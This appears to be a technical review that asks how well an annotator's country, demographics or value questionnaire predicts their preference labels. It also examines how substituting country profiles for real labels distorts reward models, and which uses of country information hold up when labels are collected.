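On the evidence so far, an annotator's country or value questionnaire predicts that annotator's choices only weakly. Knowing an annotator's demographic group adds little to predictions of their choices. A questionnaire about a person's general values is slightly better than chance at ranking that person's priorities in a concrete situation. An annotator's earlier labels are usually better predictors, if there are enough of them. Few of the tests include country, and the two best-known ones couldn't, because all their annotators lived in the United States.

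### Do groups add anything to an annotator's own labels?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran what seems to be the first test of this question under the name of the ecological fallacy. They took 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators, who had each judged whether online comments were toxic, and compared three models:

- The baseline has a shared language model that reads the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator.
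- The group model adds a layer for each demographic group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34.
- The shuffled model has the same extra layers but assigns annotators to the groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same.

Extra layers can improve a model just by making it more flexible, so real groups are informative only if they improve it more than random groups do, and they did not. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

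| Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.50 | 64.94 | 65.24 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the same was true when the researchers grouped annotators by education or sexual orientation.

The baseline had already learned from about 17 labels per annotator, so the result concerns only what knowing an annotator's group adds to those labels. Knowing the group could still help when there are no labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can help as a starting guess about an individual. They tested only one attribute at a time, and they caution that their results may not hold in other countries.

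### Does a demographic profile help with a new annotator?

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested combinations of attributes, including on new annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict individual annotators' ratings in five tasks: how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text is, and whether a chatbot conversation is safe. The model received the text either alone or with the annotator's profile (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both.

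When annotators from the training data rated new texts, the profile improved the predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. The number contains no information about the person, so the model must have learned each annotator's habits from their labels. Using the profile and the number together was not substantially better than using the number alone. For annotators absent from the training data, the profile gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

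To find out why the profile helped only with familiar annotators, the researchers compared people with common and unique profiles. The gains were largest for annotators with a unique combination of attributes, and there was no consistent gain for those with common profiles. If a pool contains only one white man over 65 with a doctorate, that description is enough to identify him.

Country could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a pool has one Chilean annotator, who happens to dislike long answers. A model that receives each annotator's country will predict this person's labels better than a model that doesn't, and the developer may conclude that the model has learned something about Chileans. Testing it on other Chileans would expose the mistake. The 2025 study can't show how often this happens because its annotators were also all from the United States.

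### Evidence that demographics are more useful

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, using the 2023 study's toxicity dataset. They combined many attributes, including education, political ideology and race, and trained their model to give similar representations to annotators who label alike. Its F1 score was 0.645, against 0.543 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They argue that such layers can't learn much from about 20 labels each, which is a fair criticism of the 2023 design.

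But 0.543 is a low score to beat, because F1 here covers only the toxic label, and a rule that always answered "toxic" would score about 0.62 on their test set. They also split the data by text, so about two thirds of the test annotators in the toxicity data, and nearly all of those in a second dataset on hate speech, also appear in the training data. A detailed profile could again have served to identify the individual annotator, and the researchers report no comparison with shuffled profiles.

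The gain also depends on the encoder, the model that turns the text into numbers.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech nearly disappears. A gain of 0.03 to 0.04 on toxicity remains, so demographics may help a little there. However, the text-only models learned from majority votes and the models given demographics learned from individual labels, which could also explain the difference.

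Demographics predict an annotator's choices better when the question is closely related to the demographic attribute. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, where political affiliation was highly predictive. In the other four datasets with demographic information, short descriptions of a person's values were more informative than demographics. A language model wrote these descriptions from a sample of the person's own ratings, so they still depend on having earlier labels from that person. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports a similar result for Reddit users' verdicts on social norms. Of the facts people disclosed about themselves, demographics were the most useful for predicting their verdicts, but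 five of the person's comments on similar cases were more useful than demographics.

A group may also differ from others only on certain items. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) used a multilevel model to look for such differences. In the two datasets it analysed in full, one on offensiveness and one on hate speech, no annotator characteristic had a clear overall effect. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. An earlier analysis of the same data had found overall differences between groups, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that these may have disappeared because their model includes a term for each annotator. The offensiveness data contains about 50 ratings from each of 262 annotators. Without that term, a regression treats 50 ratings from one strict older woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence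 about older women.

### What predicts preference labels?

All of these studies concern judgements of single texts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) instead tested predictions of which AI answers people would prefer, using data from 1,396 PRISM participants living in 35 countries. Before chatting, the participants had rated how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings relate more directly to the choice between answers than Schwartz's or Hofstede's questions do, so they should be more likely to predict it.

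The researchers first built a model without information about the participant, using features such as an answer's length, its relevance, and which language model wrote it. For pairs of answers that a participant had scored differently, this model identified the higher-scoring one 65.8 percent of the time. The researchers then added information about the participant.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
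|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, linked to how others perceived each language model | +0.02 |
| Personal feature weights, from the participant's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Personal taste for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Written feedback from the participant's other conversations | +0.13 |
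| A more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding demographics made the predictions worse, presumably because the model learned chance patterns among the participants it was trained on. The test did not isolate country, so a particular country could still be informative. Stated priorities did not detectably improve the predictions, but participants who said they cared more about an attribute gave somewhat higher ratings to language models that other people perceived as strong on it.

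Earlier ratings helped little here, unlike annotator numbers in *Beyond Demographics*. The participants had stable differences. For example, most rewarded longer answers, but the estimated spread implies that about 9 percent would prefer shorter ones, other things being equal. But with a median of only six conversations each, there was too little data to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of just 0.02. The annotators in *Beyond Demographics* gave about 56 labels each, on tasks that stayed the same throughout.

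### From a questionnaire to a concrete situation

Testing whether a value questionnaire predicts judgements requires both from the same people. Yao and colleagues' Re³Culture dataset has both for more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants completed Schwartz's PVQ-21 and Hofstede's VSM 2013, then chose questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to divide it from others. One question was whether neighbours should pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. For each question, participants selected and ranked the values that mattered to their judgement and wrote an answer. The dataset has more than 6,000 answered questions.

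Suppose someone answering the heatwave question ranks people's freedom to choose first and responsible use of resources second. The language model GPT-5.4 assigned each such value to one of Schwartz's ten, which here might be self-direction and universalism. The questionnaire predicts this order correctly if the person's PVQ-21 score is higher for self-direction than for universalism. Across all such pairs, people's own questionnaires predicted the order correctly about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random ordering. They were more accurate than the questionnaires of people with very different values, so they contained a little relevant information.

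The language model may have weakened the measured link by assigning some values to the wrong category, which pulls the result towards 50 percent. But random errors are unlikely to hide a strong link. Even if they had made half of the comparisons random, the questionnaires would have been right on only 56 percent of the rest. A more serious limitation is that the test compares only values that the person had selected for the question. A questionnaire might be better at predicting which values someone will consider relevant.

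Priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15, as shares of the total weight on all ten values). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity (0.36 against 0.12). A questionnaire gives one ranking of the two values, which can't fit both topics.

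On the Schwartz questionnaire, average profiles differed almost as much between demographic groups within a culture, such as age groups or regions (0.306 points per value), as between cultures (0.354). The true difference within cultures is probably smaller, because the averages of small groups vary more by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of 30 people from the same population will differ by about 0.19 on average, but two groups of 175 by only 0.08. The four cultures are also all Asian, and three of them share a Confucian heritage, so countries from around the world would differ more.

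Yao and colleagues asked participants about their own values and about the values of most people in their culture. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models played members of a culture, their answers were nearly always closer to the values people attributed to their community than to the values people reported for themselves. The models' answers also varied less than those of real subgroups. A model's guess about a Korean annotator may therefore resemble what Koreans believe other Koreans value.

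### Do people choose answers because of their values?

Even a perfect measure of someone's values would predict their choices poorly if they chose for other reasons. Yao and colleagues examined 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics, from 200 participants, and had GPT-5.4 classify the reasons participants gave in their written feedback. Participants cited agreement with their own values in 11.4 percent of cases, helpfulness in 55.7 percent and factual quality in 29.5 percent. The rate for values was 5.7 percent in the quarter of answer pairs whose values were most similar, 15.5 and 13.9 percent in the next two quarters, and 10.4 percent in the most different quarter, so it did not rise steadily as the answers' values diverged.

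These figures probably understate the role of values. A religious person may call an answer helpful partly because it takes faith seriously, and a classifier that counts only explicit reasons will miss this. People also mention values more readily when asked about them directly. PRISM participants rated, from 1 to 100, how much each of seven considerations mattered to their choice. In Chen and colleagues' sample, which covers conversations on any subject, the average rating was 67 for reflecting the participant's values and 83 for helpfulness. So values matter to many choices, but so do qualities that people from any country may want.

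Different values can also lead to the same choice. In Re³Culture, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. If asked to compare AI answers, the two might have chosen the same one, though a developer who knew only their values could have expected them to disagree.

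### From country to value to choice

We can now estimate how much a country reveals about a choice through a single value. If country affects the choice only through that value, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

r(country, choice) = r(country, value) × r(value, choice)

1. Suppose the between-country share of the value is 0.10, a plausible figure for general values. The best possible country score is the country's true mean, which correlates with individuals' values at √0.10, or 0.32.
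2. Suppose the value correlates at 0.2 with the choice.
3. The country then correlates with the choice at 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.06.
4. Squaring the unrounded figure gives 0.004, so country explains 0.4 percent of the variance in the choice.

If half the annotators came from countries that score high on the value and half from countries that score low, and the whole pool split evenly between answers A and B, 0.06 would mean that about 53 percent of annotators from high-scoring countries picked A, compared with 47 percent from low-scoring countries.

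The 0.2 in step 2 is an assumption, and a fairly generous one compared with the result in Re³Culture. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, ordering 53 percent of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and a correlation of 0.2 would give 56 percent. The link will be stronger for some choices, so the table also includes a link of 0.5. It also includes a between-country share of 0.26, the average for questions about religion in the World Values Survey.

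| Between-country share of the value | Correlation of value with choice | Correlation of country with choice | Variance explained by country | Variance explained by the person's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.5% | 25% |

The last row might describe the choice between religious and secular advice for someone who is grieving. Even there, country explains only about a quarter as much variance as the annotator's own religiosity. With a share of 0.10, it explains a tenth as much. A published national culture score explains even less because it is only a proxy for the country's true mean. If the two correlate at 0.5, the score explains 0.1 percent of the variance in the first row.

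An annotator's country may influence their choices through values other than the one measured, and its language, laws and local norms may influence them directly. An annotator in Japan may reject an answer that recommends a 20 percent tip because people there don't usually tip, whatever the annotator thinks about hierarchy or tradition. Someone in India may prefer the answer that gets Indian law right. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that judgements in social situations depend on shared expectations as well as on a person's own values.

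Such direct effects could easily be larger than the indirect one. If they added 0.2 to the correlation in the first row, country would explain about 7 percent of the variance instead of 0.4 percent. They could also work in the opposite direction and cancel the indirect effect. The calculation therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much an annotator's country can matter. It still counts against using national culture scores to predict choices, because Hofstede's table doesn't cover things like tipping customs or Indian law. A developer can detect those effects only in labels from people who live in the country. The safety datasets include such labels, and in them cultural zones accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in annotators' strictness.

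## What happens to a reward model when a country profile stands in for annotators' own labels?

A reward model trained on a country profile learns the country's typical preference, usually in exaggerated form, and misses the disagreement among its people. Developers can bring the profile into training in four ways: by filling in missing labels with the country's majority choice, having a language model play a national persona, discarding annotators whose answers differ from those expected, or training a separate reward model for each country.

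In the earlier example of the grieving user, answer A offers comfort through faith and answer B gives secular advice. Suppose 60 percent of choices in country X favour A, and 40 percent in country Y. A Bradley-Terry model trained on real labels sets the reward for A minus the reward for B to the log-odds of choosing A, which is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 in X and −0.41 in Y. The two populations are very similar, since two random people from X make the same choice 52 percent of the time and a random person from X agrees with one from Y 48 percent of the time. Country accounts for 4 percent of the variance in choices.

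### Filling in labels from the majority

If the developer fills in A for everyone in X, 40 percent of the labels are wrong. Because every label is A, a larger difference in reward always lowers the training penalty, so the difference grows until training ends or some other constraint stops it. Suppose it reaches 4.6, a predicted probability of 99 percent. The average penalty on the real choices in X is then 1.85, compared with 0.67 for the correct difference and 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally. The developer won't notice that the trained model is worse than both if the test labels come from the same profile.

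Even when 30 of the 100 labels are real and the other 70 are filled in from the country profile, 88 percent of the labels are A and the difference in reward is 1.99, almost five times too large.

Doing the same in Y makes every label there B. The two countries now look completely opposed, although people from different countries agree nearly as often as people from the same country. If the developer instead pools equal numbers of labels from both countries, A gets 50 percent and the difference in reward is zero, as it would be if nobody had a preference.

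Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for how rewards affect the language model. Training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(difference/β), where the difference is A's reward minus B's and β is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the model writes A 60 percent of the time when the difference is 0.41 and 99 percent of the time when it is 4.6. But with β at 0.1, even the correct difference of 0.41 leads to A 98 percent of the time, so accurate labels are not enough to keep the minority's answer in use.

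Rewards taken from survey percentages can have the same effect. In one of the baselines that Luo and colleagues compared with ACE-Align, the reward for an answer was the share of survey respondents who gave it. If respondents split 60 to 40 on a question, always giving the majority answer earns 0.60 on average, whereas giving the two answers in their true proportions earns 0.52. The reward therefore favours erasing the minority even when the percentages are right. Another of their baselines avoids this by rewarding answers that the model gives less often than people do.

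### Having a language model play a national persona

Developers of culturally adapted models already write personas from national averages. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turned Hofstede's scores into phrases such as "highly hierarchical" to guide role-played conversations. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) wrote four personas per country from World Values Survey means, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole population.

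If the persona for X picks A every time, the result is the same as filling in the majority label. The developer could instead sample the persona's answers so that 60 percent are A. The reward model would then learn the correct reward difference of 0.41, but only because the developer already knew the percentage. The simulated annotators would also have no stable preferences, so their labels couldn't show which preferences go together in a real person.

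More detailed personas don't necessarily help. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small language models on real people's answers to the World Values Survey in 14 countries. Each persona included region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status as well as country. Fine-tuning made the models' answers more similar to those of the people they were playing, but it also made personas from different countries answer more alike. On a measure of how much answers differed between countries, humans scored 37.9, the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2, and every fine-tuned model scored below 11. One version of Gemma-2 fell to 0.5, which means its personas gave practically identical answers whatever their country.

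The example suggests why. If a persona's attributes barely predict whether someone prefers A, the best single guess for almost everyone in X is A. Always guessing A is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for guessing in proportion to the real split. A model trained to match individual answers can therefore improve its score by giving the same answer for everyone.

Matching a population's overall ranking does not make a simulator accurate about individual members either. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play individual PRISM participants. It nearly reproduced their overall ratings of four chatbots but identified a person's favourite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

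### Discarding annotators who give unexpected answers

Developers need a way to remove annotators who click without reading. Suppose each annotator in X labels ten pairs like the one about grief, and the developer drops anyone who gives the expected answer, A, fewer than five times. This filter keeps anyone who clicks A every time without reading. If 60 percent of annotators always pick A and 40 percent never do, it removes the entire minority, and the remaining labels are all A. If every annotator instead has a 60 percent chance of picking A on each pair, the filter removes about 17 percent of them by chance, and the share of A labels rises from 60 to 65 percent.

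*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary spammer filters, which compare annotators with one another, on safety ratings from 123 annotators, 19 of them known spammers, and survey answers from 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them known spammers. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed with the others. Once a filter removed more than about 5 percent of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out were unusually repetitive rather than random.

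A filter based on a national profile would probably do worse, because its standard might not come from anyone who had read the two answers. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a partial remedy by estimating separate correct labels for different subpopulations, so that systematic disagreement isn't mistaken for incompetence. But if the developer uses countries as the subpopulations, the 40 percent in X are still a minority within their subpopulation.

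### Two countries with the same 60 percent

Here too, the 60 percent could come from annotators who are all torn between the answers or from two camps with firm, opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a developer who collects only anonymous choices between two answers can't tell these cases apart, however many labels there are. A third possibility is that many annotators have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice.

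| Annotators in country X | Share of choices for A | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A six times in ten | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% never do | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Only the last column differs, and filling it in requires repeated labels from identified annotators. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance among annotators' average choices, coding A as +1 and B as −1. This variance equals twice the gap between the last two columns, which is 0, 0.96 and 0.16 for the three rows. With a "no preference" button, indifferent annotators could report their indifference directly.

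If a developer asks 50 annotators the same question twice, about 24 should change their answer in the first case and none in the second, so even a small check can distinguish the two extremes. The calculation assumes that the second choice is independent of the first, given the person's tastes. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Waiting before asking again should reduce this effect.

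The developer should build different systems in these cases. If everyone picks A six times in ten, one reward model with a reward difference of 0.41 describes each person correctly. If the population is divided, a system that always gives A fails the same 40 percent every time, while one that learns from a person's earlier choice, or asks whether faith matters to them, could satisfy everyone. The developer can't tell which system to build from a profile that records only "60 percent prefer A".

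Real disagreement may often be closer to the divided case. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that different annotators' judgements of AI answers often form clusters or opposite poles instead of varying slightly around a mean. This doesn't establish that the same people stay in the same cluster from one item to the next. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that adding response times to anonymous choices can identify the average strength of preference in a mixed pool if all annotators are equally cautious in deciding, though an average doesn't identify who holds which preference.

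### What one reward model learns from people who differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another candidate answer.

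Borda count can differ from the ranking by average benefit because choices don't record how much people care. Suppose the 60 percent in X who prefer A value it 1 point more than B, while the other 40 percent value A 5 points less than B because religious advice upsets them. On average, A is worse by 1.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5), yet the reward model ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few users who need them.

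The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. But in general, no method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended this impossibility result to any continuous model of how people choose.

They also showed that the ranking can depend on which other answers the developer includes. In their example, two equally common types of people value three answers as follows.

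| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. But if answer 3's share of the alternatives shown rises from 2 to 4 percent, standard training ranks answer 1 above answer 2 instead of below it, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 American survey questions, using rewards estimated from the answers of political groups. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

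Giving the reward model each annotator's country removes only that fact from the hidden context. In the divided version of X and Y, country accounts for 4 percent of the variance in choices, and whatever accounts for the other 96 percent stays hidden.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

One alternative is to predict a range of rewards for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without indicating which was which. The text explained 0.53 of the variation in reward, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone. This drop showed that the model's input was missing information that affected the labels.

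But the spread is hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying all the mean rewards and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A difference in mean reward of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 predicts 60 percent for A, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. They solve this by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether it exceeds a low threshold of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Their method improved predictions on four datasets with split votes. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimated spread reflects those models' judgements as well as the annotators'.

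Another approach trains several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) chooses them so that the share preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For X, six of ten functions would prefer A. This preserves the minority preference without using nationality, though the split would be the same if everyone in X were merely inconsistent. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes a fixed number of hidden subpopulations, each with its own reward function, and estimates the subpopulations from the labels instead of defining them in advance.

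Personalised reward models go further and use labels from identified people. *PerSPL* (2026) divides them into three families:

- Some give a shared model extra input about the user, such as a persona or examples of earlier choices.
- Some add a few personal parameters to a shared model.
- Some use meta-learning, which trains a starting model that can adapt to a new person from a few labels.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a simple reward model with personal weights. A shared part of the model scores each answer on several features, and a person's reward for the answer is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Suppose answer A scores 1 for religious content and 0.2 for practical advice, and answer B scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 1.1 and B a reward of 0.5. Someone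 from the same country with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A −0.3 and B 1. The model learns the features from everyone's labels, so it has to learn only the weights for each person.

The best test with real users is the PRISM-X experiment, in which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original PRISM study. Each participant compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another also had personal parameters fitted to the participant's own ratings. A third received a written description of the participant, based on demographics or on a summary that included earlier preferences. The fourth was the original model.

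| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the original, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | (reference) |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse pool, and personal parameters added only about 1.5 points. The written descriptions made the chatbot less popular, largely because its answers were shorter. The experiment included no chatbot trained for a single country, so it can't rule out that one would help. But it shows that pooling labels from many countries can work well even for people who differ.

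### Is there a case for one reward model per country?

A separate reward model for each country is the most defensible of the four substitutions if it learns from real labels. In the example, it would correctly learn 0.41 for X and −0.41 for Y. Giving everyone in X answer A and everyone in Y answer B would match 60 percent of choices, while giving everyone the same answer would match 50 percent. In each country, 40 percent would still get the answer they didn't want.

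Supporters of country profiles can point out that individuals provide very little data. *Drift* (2025) notes that each PRISM user contributed at most 50 instances, too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. How well a person's own few labels compare with the country's majority depends on how consistent people are. Suppose 75 percent of people in country X pick A seven times in ten and the rest pick it three times in ten, which again gives 60 percent overall. Following the country's majority is then right 60 percent of the time. Copying a person's one earlier choice on a similar question is right 58 percent of the time, and following the majority of three earlier choices is right 61 percent of the time. If people instead pick their favourite answer nine times in ten, copying a single earlier choice is right 82 percent of the time. A country average is therefore useful for a newcomer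 whose choices are inconsistent, but it loses its advantage once that person has provided a few labels. Partial pooling lets a developer combine the country average with the person's own labels.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* tested country-specific training on PRISM labels from seven countries. It started with two existing "global" reward models and trained a separate version of each on each country's labels. The table gives the average percentage of choices by that country's annotators that the models predicted correctly.

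| Labels used for training | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| None from the country | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All labels from the country | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Only labels that contradict the global model | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| All labels, with less weight on those that strongly contradict the global model | 61.1 | 63.0 |

Country labels improved the older OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points but made almost no difference to the stronger Tülu 3. Even the 3.6-point gain may not be due to nationality, because the comparison didn't include a model trained on the same number of PRISM labels from other countries. The country samples were also small. The study included only countries with more than 20 participants and held out 15 percent of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have had six people in its test set.

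The third row shows the risk of training on whatever seems distinctive of a country. Those models predicted the country's own choices correctly only 39 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. People in the seven countries agreed with the global Tülu 3 model more often than not, but the filter had removed all the labels where they did. Reversing all of the global model's verdicts would have been right about 37 percent of the time, which suggests that training had mainly taught the new models to contradict it.

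Giving less weight to contradictory labels has the opposite problem. Suppose the global model scores B 2 points above A. At the method's default setting, each label for A in country X then gets a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.14, while each label for B keeps a weight of 1. The 60 percent who chose A now account for only 17 percent of the total weight, so the best fit favours B. The researchers intended the weights to reduce the influence of errors and extreme views, but the weights can also reverse a country's majority preference. The researchers also acknowledge that treating the country as the unit can hide minorities within it.

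Shared norms and laws are a better reason to take account of country. If 95 percent of annotators in X prefer the answer that states X's tenancy law correctly, a reward model for X that predicts this preference will be wrong about few of them. But the preference depends on where the user's tenancy is, not on the annotator's nationality or values. A French annotator who knows the flat is in India should also prefer the answer that gets Indian law right, if they can check it. The developer could use the same reward model everywhere and include the location and the law in its input.

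Naming a country in the input may not be enough for the model to use such facts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether reward models could choose the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, for ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5 percent of the time on average. Questions about values were the hardest. Most models' scores depended more on surface features, such as the language or an explicit cultural label, than on the relevant cultural content. A reward model for X might therefore favour an answer that mentions X by name over one that states X's law correctly.

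## What may country information be used for when labels are collected and modelled?

Developers can safely use country information to decide where to recruit annotators, weight labels to match a stated population, check whether a finished reward model works worse in some countries, and make a first guess about an annotator who has given few labels. The first three uses concern groups, so they require no inference about any individual. The first guess is an inference about an individual, but it does little harm if that person's own labels can soon outweigh it.

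### Recruiting so that no region is missing

National culture scores can help a developer notice that an annotator pool has no one from a region of the Inglehart-Welzel map. If a score is wrong, the only harm is that the developer pays for labels from a less useful country.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by quadrant of the map as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, partly because culturally sensitive items can go unnoticed when a quadrant is missing. None of their eight safety datasets balanced both cultural background and demographics. Traditional countries that lean towards self-expression and secular countries that lean towards survival were especially scarce.

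A handful of annotators can't represent the range of views in a country. If 20 percent of its people hold some view, there is a 51 percent chance that none of three randomly drawn annotators holds it. The chance is 11 percent with ten annotators and 1 percent with twenty. The annotators also need to differ from one another. Yao and colleagues recruited over 150 people per culture across age groups and genders, as well as across regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. They aimed to cover the variation within each culture, without claiming to match the population's exact proportions. Keeping only one demographic group moved the value profile further from the full sample's than keeping a random subset did.

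The answers being compared also need to express different values. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. They then aimed to fine-tune models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values, using a language model to pick the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers did little better than they had before fine-tuning, while those fine-tuned on answers written to differ won roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

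### The opposite error: judging a country by its annotators

It is also a mistake to infer a country's preferences from the few people there who label AI outputs. Suppose 12 of 20 annotators in country X pick answer A. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the country that would pick A would run from 39 to 78 percent. Hiring more annotators narrows the interval but doesn't correct for differences between people who sign up and people who don't.

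Those differences can be large. For *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018) surveyed workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, then one of the two biggest platforms for small online tasks. They kept 11,946 responses from 2016 and 2017. Most workers in every country were between 18 and 34. Men were the majority except in the United States and the Philippines, and at least 30 percent of workers in each country had a bachelor's degree. The Indian and Filipino workers were the most educated, so a pool of Indian workers may be even less typical of India than a pool of American workers is of the United States.

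The survey was in English, and the researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check, whether through carelessness or poor English. They removed 17 percent of respondents in the United States and 51 percent in Indonesia. A developer who applies the same check everywhere may therefore end up with Indonesian annotators who are unusually fluent in English, alongside ordinary Americans.

*Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries* recruited participants through two such platforms. Its Indian sample was 82 percent male with an average age of 28, while its American sample was 49 percent male with an average age of 35. If two groups like these preferred different answers, the reason could be age or gender rather than country, which is why Hofstede insisted on matched samples.

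Posch and colleagues review earlier research that found American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk more representative than in-person convenience samples, but less representative than national probability samples. *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* notes that these workers have long been younger, more educated and poorer than the US population, and more likely to be female and white.

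### Weighting labels to a stated population

If a developer knows how the annotators differ from a population, the simplest correction is to give each label a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this with simulated annotators and 3,000 real tweets. Half of their population was quicker to find a tweet offensive, and half was slower. In one training set, each tweet had six labels from the slower type and three from the quicker type. Dividing each type's share of the population by its share of the labels gives a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for the slower type and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for the quicker type. A label from the quicker type should therefore count twice as much, so the researchers duplicated those labels.

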